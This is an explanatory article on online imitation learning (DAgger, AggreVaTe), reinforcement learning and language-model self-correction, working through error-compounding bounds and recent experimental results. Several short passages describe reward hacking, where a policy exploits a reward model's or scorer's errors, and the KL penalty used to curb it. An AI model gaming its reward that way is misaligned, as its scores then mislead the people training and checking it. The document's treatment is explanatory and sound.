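# Online imitation learning and reinforcement learning as foundations for teaching language models to self-improve

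## Language models as policies, and two meanings of self-improvement

A large language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written. They then make it useful for answering questions through post-training, which often includes training on text the model itself has produced, after that text has been graded or corrected.

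People use "self-improvement" both for training that updates a model's weights and for a model with fixed weights revising an answer. Much of the theory behind both practices comes from imitation learning and reinforcement learning, two older fields that developed around robots and games. In imitation learning, a learner copies a teacher, and in the online version the teacher corrects the learner in whatever situations the learner's own actions lead to. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets a reward, a number for how well an attempt went, and has no teacher to copy. Both fields train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

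### One model, two scales

For a language model the situation is the text so far. What counts as an action is a matter of choice. It can be a single token, or it can be the whole response y to a prompt x, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model can be viewed as a policy that chooses one token at a time or as one that chooses a whole response at once. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2. The model is the same on both views, but a 500-token response is 500 decisions on the first and one decision on the second, and some guarantees weaken as the number of decisions grows. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for the whole-response view when the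 reward arrives only at the end of a response. In their experiments on training from human preferences, dropping the token-level view did not reduce quality.

### How training moves the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest method. Someone supplies good responses, and training adjusts the weights θ to make those responses likely:

maximize Σ log π_θ(y | x) over the supplied pairs (x, y).

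Raising the probability of a supplied response from 0.2 to 0.5 raises its log-probability from −1.61 to −0.69. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this stage as teaching format and the basics of following instructions. One weakness is distribution shift. During training, the model predicts each token from text somebody else wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier text, which may contain mistakes.

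Reinforcement learning replaces the supplied response with a reward r(x, y). The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a check such as "1 if the final number matches the answer key, otherwise 0". The simplest way to raise it is to let the model answer, score the answer, and push up the answer's probability in proportion to its score. On average the weights then move in the direction

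E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where y is a response drawn from the model itself and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. This is the policy gradient. With rewards of 0 and 1 the wrong answers drop out, and each step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

Practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues favor the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model gives four answers and one is right. The right one scores 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so the wrong ones become less likely. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the weights don't change.

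A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximizes its score alone may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over responses y.

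Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times this quantity. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and only A earns a reward of 1. Without the penalty, training pushes the probability of A toward 1. With β = 1, it stops near 0.73, where a slight further increase would raise the penalty as much as the expected reward. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. It is 0.37 for (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5), and 0.51 the other way round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs leave the penalty out. This may be because an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model.

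Two further methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If each draw is right with probability p and the scorer is perfect, at least one of N draws is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 83% for p = 0.2 and N = 8. With an imperfect scorer, a larger N also raises the risk of picking a response that scores well only because of the scorer's errors, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no scorer because it keeps the most frequent final answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With more draws, best-of-N becomes more likely to find the right answer, but majority voting becomes more likely to return the wrong one. Training on the majority answer then strengthens the error,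 which is the main objection that *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises to the method.

### Turns and rounds

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of improvement over turns, where a turn is one complete attempt at an answer. The problem is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. In the first turn, the model correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. It then receives a standard instruction that there might be an error. In the second turn, it replaces 8 with 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. The model's weights do not change between turns, and the instruction does not reveal whether the first answer was wrong.

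Improvement over rounds changes the model's weights. In each round, developers generate data with the current model, train on that data, and start the next round with the resulting model. Revising an answer in a second turn helps with only one question, but a change to the weights affects the answers to all later questions and can make them better or worse.

Surveys still distinguish the two meanings of self-improvement, but less clearly than they used to. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives refinement during use its own heading, but includes under it test-time training, which changes the model's weights while the model works on a question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on such methods, which it treats as a middle ground between the two meanings.

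The two meanings overlap most directly when the rounds of training teach a model to revise its answers. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents RISE, which trains a model on its own attempts followed by better ones. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Wu and colleagues measured the two kinds of improvement separately and together in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which initially averaged 34.8% on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Repeated revision with fixed weights raised the average to 39.7%. Training the gains from revision into the weights raised the first-attempt average to 42.0%, and revision after that training raised it to 50.5%. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, but the estimate is rough because each set has only about thirty problems. The training also used those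 same problems, without their answers, so the results are weaker evidence of improvement on new problems.

### Where the correction comes from

A model can get better answers to learn from in several ways. A person, a stronger model, or a copy of the same model with more information can act as a teacher and supply them. A verifier, such as an answer key or a test suite, can check the answers the model produces. Or the model can work alone, using only its own evaluation of what it writes.

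RISE has one variant that takes corrections from a stronger model and another that samples several revisions from the model itself and keeps the best. Qu and colleagues call the second variant self-distillation, a name that can mislead because the method still needs an answer key to pick the best revision. The timing of outside help also matters. SCoRe uses an answer checker during training but not afterwards, so the finished model has to revise unaided. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) comes closer to using the model alone. Models do much worse when a user reveals a problem piece by piece than when they see it all at once, so the paper trains each model to match the answers it gives with the whole problem in view. On mathematics, the trained models scored 92–100% of what they had scored when shown the whole problem at once. However, the warm-up stage still trains on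 final answers already selected as correct.

During use, the value of outside feedback depends heavily on its content. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 30 tasks, with up to four turns per task. The model solved 5 in a single attempt, 8 with a generic request to correct itself, 7 when told only that there was an error, and 27 with diagnostic feedback. Similarly, in *RefineBench* (2025), the best model reached only 31.3% when refining on its own, while some models came close to perfect within five turns when told what to fix.

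A single bit of feedback can still be useful. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models whether their answers to four-option questions were right, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. Much of this gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time. They were worse at correcting wrong answers. Two of the five models corrected only about 17% of them, whereas dropping the wrong option and guessing among the other three would correct a third on average.

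### The 2023 finding and what has become of it

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of the best-known gains relied on the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A model that stops whenever its answer is right never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so revising cannot lower its accuracy. They took the correct answers away and called the remaining task intrinsic self-correction, which means improving an answer with no outside information about whether it was right.

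The procedure asked the model for an answer, then for a review of that answer, and then repeated the question with the review included. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy had risen from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers guided the process. Without them, it fell to 75.1% after one revision and 74.7% after a second, while GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Voting among nine independent answers from a version of GPT-3.5 reached 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 83.0% for a debate among copies of the model that used the same number of responses.

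Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the bookkeeping behind such losses:

change in accuracy = (1 − Acc₀) × recovery rate − Acc₀ × harm rate,

where Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first attempt, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that starts at 95% and spoils just 2% of its right answers must repair 38% of its wrong ones to break even. Strong models have more to lose.

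The models in those experiments are now several generations old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the exercise with five newer ones. With results pooled across the models, a second look without feedback helped on every benchmark. It helped most on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these, DeepSeek V3.1 went from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, and there were losses. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, got worse at the word game Codenames, where it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns.

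Other measurements from 2026 are less encouraging. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on mathematical multiple-choice questions. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The wording of the prompt explains some of these declines. Tao and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which encourages changes, and a more neutral request hurt performance less on a movie-rating task.

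A second turn also has less left to correct in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and already recheck their work in the first turn. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer, and all the reflections together raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

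So the 2023 claim that language models cannot correct themselves no longer holds where answers are easy to check. On many other tasks, rechecking an answer without outside help probably makes little difference on average and still makes some answers worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is about a year old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than these figures.

### What it can mean to converge

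When either kind of self-improvement is repeated, "converges" can mean at least three things. The weights may settle, so that another round of training leaves them unchanged. The outputs may settle, so that another turn or round yields the same answers, or the same probabilities over answers. The third meaning is that accuracy approaches a limit.

Any of these can happen without the others. In the four-answer example above, a question produces no update when every sampled answer is wrong. The weights can then stay fixed with accuracy at zero, and because the model still samples at random, it can keep giving different wrong answers. The weights can also change without changing the outputs, since many settings of the weights give the same probabilities. The outputs can also settle on a wrong answer, which the model then repeats every time.

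The third meaning has a simple formula for revision over turns. Suppose each turn fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, always the same f and b. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy after t revisions is then

Acc_t = L − α^t (L − Acc₀), with L = f / (f + b) and α = 1 − f − b.

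With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the limit L is 75%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 60%, then 66%, and continues toward 75%. One that starts at 90% falls to 84% and continues down toward the same limit, a pattern much like the one Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-4. Even at the limit, some answers keep changing, with 7.5% of the questions going from wrong to right each turn and another 7.5% from right to wrong.

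Yang and colleagues found that the formula fitted five successive revisions well across several models and datasets. When they added a perfect verifier, so that b = 0, accuracy climbed toward 100%, as the formula predicts. But a fixed f is an average over questions. The questions the model still gets wrong after many turns are likely to be the hard ones, and it may never answer some of them correctly, however many turns it gets.

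## Compounding errors and the DAgger algorithm

The formula for repeated revision assumes that a model's chance of making an error stays the same from one turn to the next. Over a long task that chance often rises, because a policy's earlier actions affect which situations it faces later. Suppose a neural network learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver who kept to the middle of the lane. Almost every recorded image shows the road from there. When the network eventually steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the edge, and the camera supplies an image unlike the recorded ones. The network is more likely to err on that image, and the next error takes the car further out. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, points out that testing on held-out recordings does not reveal this problem. In a video-game version of the task, the error on held-out recordings was close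 to the training error, but the car still left the road.

This is distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained model encounters when it acts on its own. Let d_π denote the mix of situations that a policy π reaches over the T steps of a task, where T is called the horizon. For the car, a step is one steering decision. Training π on recordings of a teacher π* makes its errors rare under d_π*, but when π acts on its own, only its errors under d_π matter.

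The shift can be severe when a policy's last action is among its next inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at yellow lights from recordings of human drivers. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the rule "brake if you were braking" predicts the recorded actions very well. But if a car that has learned this rule brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. A language model is always subject to this kind of feedback because everything it writes becomes part of its input.

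Long tasks are hard for language models even without distribution shift. At 99% accuracy per step, half of all attempts contain an error by step 69. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate per step also rises when earlier answers are wrong. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total, adding one word's number per turn. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in larger models. It did not fall in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong.

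Reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one wrong solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem afresh. On ten of the harder problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. The wrong solutions came from a fixed set of models, so the test measures sensitivity to errors in general more than sensitivity to a model's own errors. When an agent acts on files or websites, a mistake stays in its record and may also change its environment, for example by leaving a broken file behind. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that earlier tests could not separate the effects of the record from those of the changed environment, because they used invented histories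 with no environment.

### What copying can cost

Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. Let ε be the chance that the copy disagrees with the teacher in a situation the teacher reaches, averaged over the steps. The classic bound, from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, is then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

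To see why, suppose the copy and the teacher start in the same situation. Until they disagree, they face the same situations and incur the same costs, so their first disagreement happens in a situation the teacher also reaches, where the copy's error rate is known. The chance of a disagreement within T steps is at most Tε. After that, the recordings may contain nothing relevant, and in the worst case the copy incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. If the decisions had no effect on each other, as in sorting unrelated photographs, the expected number of errors would be only Tε.

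Quadratic growth can actually occur. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence of T binary labels, each from the label before. During training, the learner sees the correct previous label and errs with probability ε, but in use it sees its own previous prediction.

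Suppose the correct sequence simply repeats its first label. The learner copies its last prediction, except for an occasional slip, and a slip makes all later predictions wrong until another slip puts them right. The prediction at step t is wrong when the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding this up over all T steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

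T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound and an upper bound of T²ε = 10. While errors are still rare, doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes. On a very long sequence, the learner's chance of a mistake at each step approaches one half.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's own situations

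Since the trouble starts in situations the teacher never reached, the natural remedy is to get the teacher's advice there. One way is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy acts, the teacher says what to do in the situations that result, and a second policy learns from these answers, and so on. Each policy then meets in use the kind of situation it met in training, but a long task needs a great many policies. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in order to manage with one:

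1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those situations. The policy stays in control, and the teacher's answers serve only as training data.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
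5. Repeat from step 2 for N rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in a validation run.

RISE adapts this scheme to the revision of answers.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A policy that only copied human driving did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that only copied it often got stuck right against obstacles, because the recordings did not include that position. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in the early rounds, but then learned from the teacher how to get out.

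In an optional variant, the teacher acts with probability β during data collection, and β shrinks toward zero over the rounds. This did slightly better in Mario (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), perhaps because the early policies otherwise got stuck and filled the data with one position. DAgger's gains were smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word letter by letter. Its accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 83.6% for training with the correct previous letter.

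*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies DAgger to small language models that fix software bugs. Each step is a turn in which the model reasons and issues a command. A larger coding model served as the teacher, taking some of the turns, fewer as training went on, and supplying the preferred action for every turn. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model with 4 billion weights solved 27.3% with DAgger, compared with 22.9% after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts. A model with 8 billion weights solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the evidence of a gain is suggestive for the smaller model and firmer for the larger one.

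Li and colleagues also measured the shift directly. They let the 4-billion-parameter model act, then computed its KL divergence from the teacher on the text it produced. With ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, whereas with DAgger it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This is fairly direct evidence that training only on the teacher's attempts eventually made the student less like the teacher in situations the student itself had reached.

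### Follow the leader

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the theory of making a choice in each round before finding out its loss. The losses may change between rounds in any way, and an adversary may even choose them. In DAgger, the choice in round i is a policy π_i. The loss ℓ_i(π) is the error of a policy π, measured against the teacher, in the situations that π_i reached, so it changes as each new policy reaches different situations. Training on all the data collected so far amounts to "follow the leader", the rule of always choosing the policy that would have done best over all the earlier rounds together.

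Regret compares the sequence of policies with the best single policy in hindsight. Averaged over N rounds, it is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

A method is called no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. The term ℓ_i(π_i) is the error of policy π_i in the situations it reaches itself, an error that copying does not control. By the definition of regret, these errors average ε_N + γ_N. The smallest error cannot exceed the average, so at least one of the N policies has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N in its own situations.

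The policy that the argument guarantees to be good need not be the last one, which could in principle be the worst of all. Ross and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for a policy picked at random from the sequence, and it extends to the last policy if the mix of situations stabilizes over the rounds. Bagnell reports that the last policy is often good enough in practice.

Follow the leader can have high regret. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B. In the first round A loses 0.5 and B loses 0. After that, B and A take turns losing 1, starting with B, while the other loses nothing. The leader is always the policy about to lose, so the rule loses 1 in every round after the first, whereas sticking with either policy would lose about half as much. The usual condition for preventing this switching is strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward around its minimum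 at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. For example, when predicting a number under squared error, the leader is the average of the numbers seen so far. If they lie between 0 and 1, the hundredth can move that average by at most 0.01. With strongly convex losses, γ_N falls roughly as 1/N.

### From imitation error to total cost

A low error against the teacher still has to translate into a low cost on the task. For this, let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A small u means that mistakes are recoverable. The main result of Ross and colleagues is that, after a number of rounds on the order of uT (up to logarithmic factors), some policy π in the sequence satisfies

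J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T.

The proof swaps the learner for the teacher one step at a time. For a task of three steps, write L when the learner acts and T when the teacher does. The difference in cost between the learner and the teacher is then

J(LLL) − J(TTT) = [J(LLL) − J(LLT)] + [J(LLT) − J(LTT)] + [J(LTT) − J(TTT)].

The middle terms cancel, so this is called a telescoping sum. Each bracket compares two runs that differ only in who acts at one step. In the second bracket, for example, the learner takes the first step in both runs, so both reach step 2 in the same mix of situations. The learner then takes step 2 in one run and the teacher takes it in the other, and the teacher finishes both.

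In general, let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in situation s and leaving the rest to the teacher. The bracket for step t is the average of

Q*(s, learner's action) − Q*(s, teacher's action)

over the situations that the learner itself reaches at step t. The difference is zero where the two agree and at most u where they disagree. If the learner disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of its own situations, the T brackets add up to at most uTε. Online learning supplies a policy with ε at most ε_N + γ_N. Since γ_N falls roughly as 1/N, about uT rounds are enough to keep uTγ_N from growing with T, and what remains is uTε_N.

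That is a modest number of rounds compared with what SEARN needs, an older method described in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009). SEARN starts from the teacher and moves away from it in tiny steps, and its guarantee requires 2T³ ln T of them. For T = 100 that is about 9 million, though the paper calls this figure pessimistic. But DAgger's figure assumes unlimited data in every round. With a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows as u²T².

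With T = 100, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 1, the bound on extra cost is 0.1, compared with 10 for copying. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because copying has to match the teacher only in situations the teacher encounters, while ε_N also covers situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

After a slip, a teacher would name the correct label, but Kääriäinen's learner sees only its own wrong prediction and cannot tell that it is wrong. If slips are unavoidable, even the best policy available to the learner disagrees with the teacher about 4.7% of the time, so Tε_N is again 4.7 and DAgger brings no improvement. In handwriting recognition, the policy can recover because it also sees the image of the next letter.

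### The premises, and which are doubtful for neural networks

DAgger's guarantee requires a teacher who can give advice in any situation the learner reaches, which is often unrealistic for humans. Spencer and colleagues describe the job as giving rapid commands without seeing them take effect, and according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the teacher's makes it hard to give good corrections. The HG-DAgger variant therefore lets the person decide when to take over. A language model teacher avoids this difficulty because it can continue any text, though it is less certain that it will continue a bad text well. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that a student's errors can cause the teacher to make errors too. In the bound, u is large when the teacher cannot recover from a bad start.

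If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than T²ε. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves that when u grows in proportion to T, there are problems on which no algorithm avoids quadratic growth. When u stays constant, methods that train on the situations the learner itself reaches prevent errors from compounding. If the learner is penalized only for disagreeing with the teacher, u is at most 1, but the bound then applies to how well the learner imitates the teacher, not how well it performs the task.

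For a language model, recoverability depends on the task. A wrong line in a proof does little harm if the teacher can notice it and start again, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good. The bounds also depend on how cost is measured. If a model is scored only at the end, with a total cost of 0 or 1, its first disagreement with the teacher can add at most 1 to that cost, even under plain copying. The copying bound then drops from T²ε to Tε, and DAgger's bound is better only to the extent that u is well below 1.

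The third premise is that ε_N is small, meaning that some single policy in the class being trained can imitate the teacher in all the situations that came up. This looks like one of the safer premises for large neural networks, because they can fit very varied data, but it can fail. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied DAgger to two animal-tracking tasks on which copying had scored 0%. The score stayed at 0%, and the paper concludes that the tasks were too hard. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment used only 50 new runs per task and one round of fine-tuning. A network of any size can also fail to imitate a teacher who uses information that the network cannot see.

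Spencer and colleagues point out that if the policy class contains the teacher, enough recordings can drive the copying error to zero, leaving no errors to compound. They found that the standard robotics benchmarks of the time were this easy, and that plain copying did very well on them. The case for interaction is strongest when the learner cannot match its teacher exactly and so must make some mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that the learner can find out which mistakes seriously harm its performance only by acting. Between these extremes, Spencer and colleagues describe problems in which the teacher occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach. The learner can then use a simulator to work out how to reweight the existing recordings, without asking the teacher new questions.

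The premise of strong convexity plainly fails for neural networks. The usual training loss is convex in the scores a network gives to the possible actions, but not in the network's weights. Training may therefore stop at a policy that is far from the best one for the collected data, and the next round may produce a quite different policy. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for simpler learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, though DAgger often works well with other learners. Li and colleagues also depart from the theory by training on a fresh batch in each round instead of pooling all the data. Their good results support collecting data on the situations the student itself encounters more than they support the theorem.

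An analysis can avoid assuming convexity by assuming low regret directly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) mainly shows that offline imitation need not perform worse over a long horizon, but it also gives a bound for DAgger with any online learning method. The bound depends on how well that method estimates the teacher's policy in each round and places no condition on the shape of the loss. Nobody has shown that ordinary training of a large network keeps regret low, so the guarantee for language models is conditional on that assumption.

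### AggreVaTe and the step to reinforcement learning

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show why this is a problem with the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the teacher's advice is to keep the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off immediately can agree with the teacher almost perfectly.

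Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns from the cost of actions instead of the teacher's choices. In each run, the current policy acts until a randomly chosen step, where it tries some action, and the teacher finishes the task. The total cost from that step onward is an estimate of Q*(s, a), the quantity in the telescoping proof. The policy is then trained to choose actions with a low Q* on the data from all rounds.

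DAgger's proof charges the full u for any disagreement, however harmless. AggreVaTe works on the actual difference in cost, so a harmless disagreement counts for nothing and driving off the cliff counts for a great deal. An action that turns out better than the teacher's even counts in the learner's favor, and the learner may end up ahead of its teacher. As the number of rounds grows, the average cost of AggreVaTe's policies is at most

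J(π*) + Tε_class,

provided the online learner has no regret. Here ε_class is the average amount by which the best available policy's actions cost more than the cheapest ones, as measured by Q*. The factor u is gone from the formula, but costly mistakes still make ε_class large.

AggreVaTe needs far more data than DAgger. A run of T steps gives DAgger T examples of what the teacher would do, but gives AggreVaTe only one cost, so Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with DAgger and refining the result with AggreVaTe. A teacher who is much better than the learner can also mislead it. Suppose a narrow road along a cliff is the quickest way to the goal, and only the teacher can drive it safely. Q* measures the cost of an action when the teacher drives the rest of the way, so it gives the narrow road a low cost. The learner takes that road and eventually falls, although it could have managed a longer,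 safer one.

Li and colleagues tried a variant they call AggreVaTe-style, which solved 24.5% and 27.3% of the software tasks, somewhat less than their DAgger version. It takes only the handover from student to teacher partway through from AggreVaTe. The student still learns from the teacher's choices, so the experiment does not test learning from costs.

To move to reinforcement learning, we let the learner finish the task itself. Ross and Bagnell do this in a second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration). The learner starts from a situation drawn from some fixed distribution ν, tries an action, and continues with its own current policy. The recorded cost now reflects what the learner can do, which avoids the narrow road problem, and no teacher has to act or give advice. With rewards in place of costs, this is close to how language models learn from an answer checker, where the whole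 response is the action and the horizon is a single step. Subtracting the baseline, the average reward of the other answers, from an answer's reward estimates how much better or worse that answer was than the policy's usual result.

Without a teacher, something else has to bring the learner to the situations worth learning about. With a no-regret learner, NRPI's guarantee in the limit is that its average policy costs at most

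J(π′) + T Q_max D(ν, π′)

for any policy π′ in the class. Q_max is the largest possible cost from any point to the end of the task, and D measures how far the situations in ν differ from those that π′ reaches. Since Q_max can be as large as T, the penalty can grow as T², and the bound is informative only about policies whose situations ν matches closely. If ν came from an optimal policy, NRPI would find a policy equally good, but Ross and Bagnell knew of no method that could guarantee such a ν without already having the policy.

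## When online imitation beats offline imitation for language models

The case for DAgger over plain copying compares two upper bounds, uTε_N and T²ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, shows that the bound for copying is loose in a setting much like that of language models. In that setting, offline imitation, which trains on a fixed set of the teacher's runs, need not get worse as tasks get longer, and online imitation cannot do better without further assumptions. Yet developers who train language models often get better results online. Much of the theory since then has tried to find the assumption that fails in practice.

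### A bound without the horizon

The learner receives n complete runs of the teacher, each T steps long. From a class Π of policies it chooses the one with the lowest logarithmic loss,

Offline imitation trains the model π to minimize Σ log [ 1 / π(a | s) ], where the sum runs over every recorded action a and the situation s in which the teacher took it.

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this same loss, with tokens as the actions. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. If a checker scores only the final answer, R is 1, and if every step can earn up to 1, R is T. The class must contain the teacher's policy, and the recorded runs must come from the policy the learner is supposed to match. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the teacher's by at most

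8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear. The older analysis of copying gives a similar expression with an extra factor of T.

The reason is easiest to see when every policy in the class Π is deterministic. A policy that disagrees with the teacher at some point in a fraction p of the teacher's runs matches all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is larger than log(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is below δ/|Π|, so the chance that any such policy in the class matches all the recorded runs is below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the policy that fits the data disagrees with the teacher in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/n of runs. This fraction is the same whichever of the two is acting, because they reach the same situations until they first disagree, and each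 run with a disagreement loses at most R.

Suppose n is 1,000 and log(|Π|/δ) is 10. Then at most 1% of runs contain a disagreement, and on a 100-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step, the expected loss is at most 1. In the older argument, the per-step error rate is 1%, and in the worst case every run contains one error, at the very beginning, for a loss of 100. But a policy that erred once in every run could not have matched 1,000 recorded runs from start to finish. The bound T²ε is still correct, but it does not use the information in complete runs about how the errors cluster.

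The logarithmic loss extends the argument to policies that assign probabilities. Summing this loss over a response's tokens gives the negative log-probability of the whole response, so minimizing it fits whole responses. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, but similar bounds hold with another measure of the policy class's complexity in place of log|Π|.

Foster, Block and Misra also prove a lower bound. They construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, online or offline, loses at least a constant times T/n when each step earns a reward. Mistakes in this problem are easy to recover from (u = 1), which should favor DAgger. So no online method can improve on the offline guarantee across all problems. If the teacher acts at random, as a language model usually does, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n instead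 of 1/n. If, in addition, total reward is not limited and accumulates over the steps, the number of runs needed can grow as T² for both online and offline learners.

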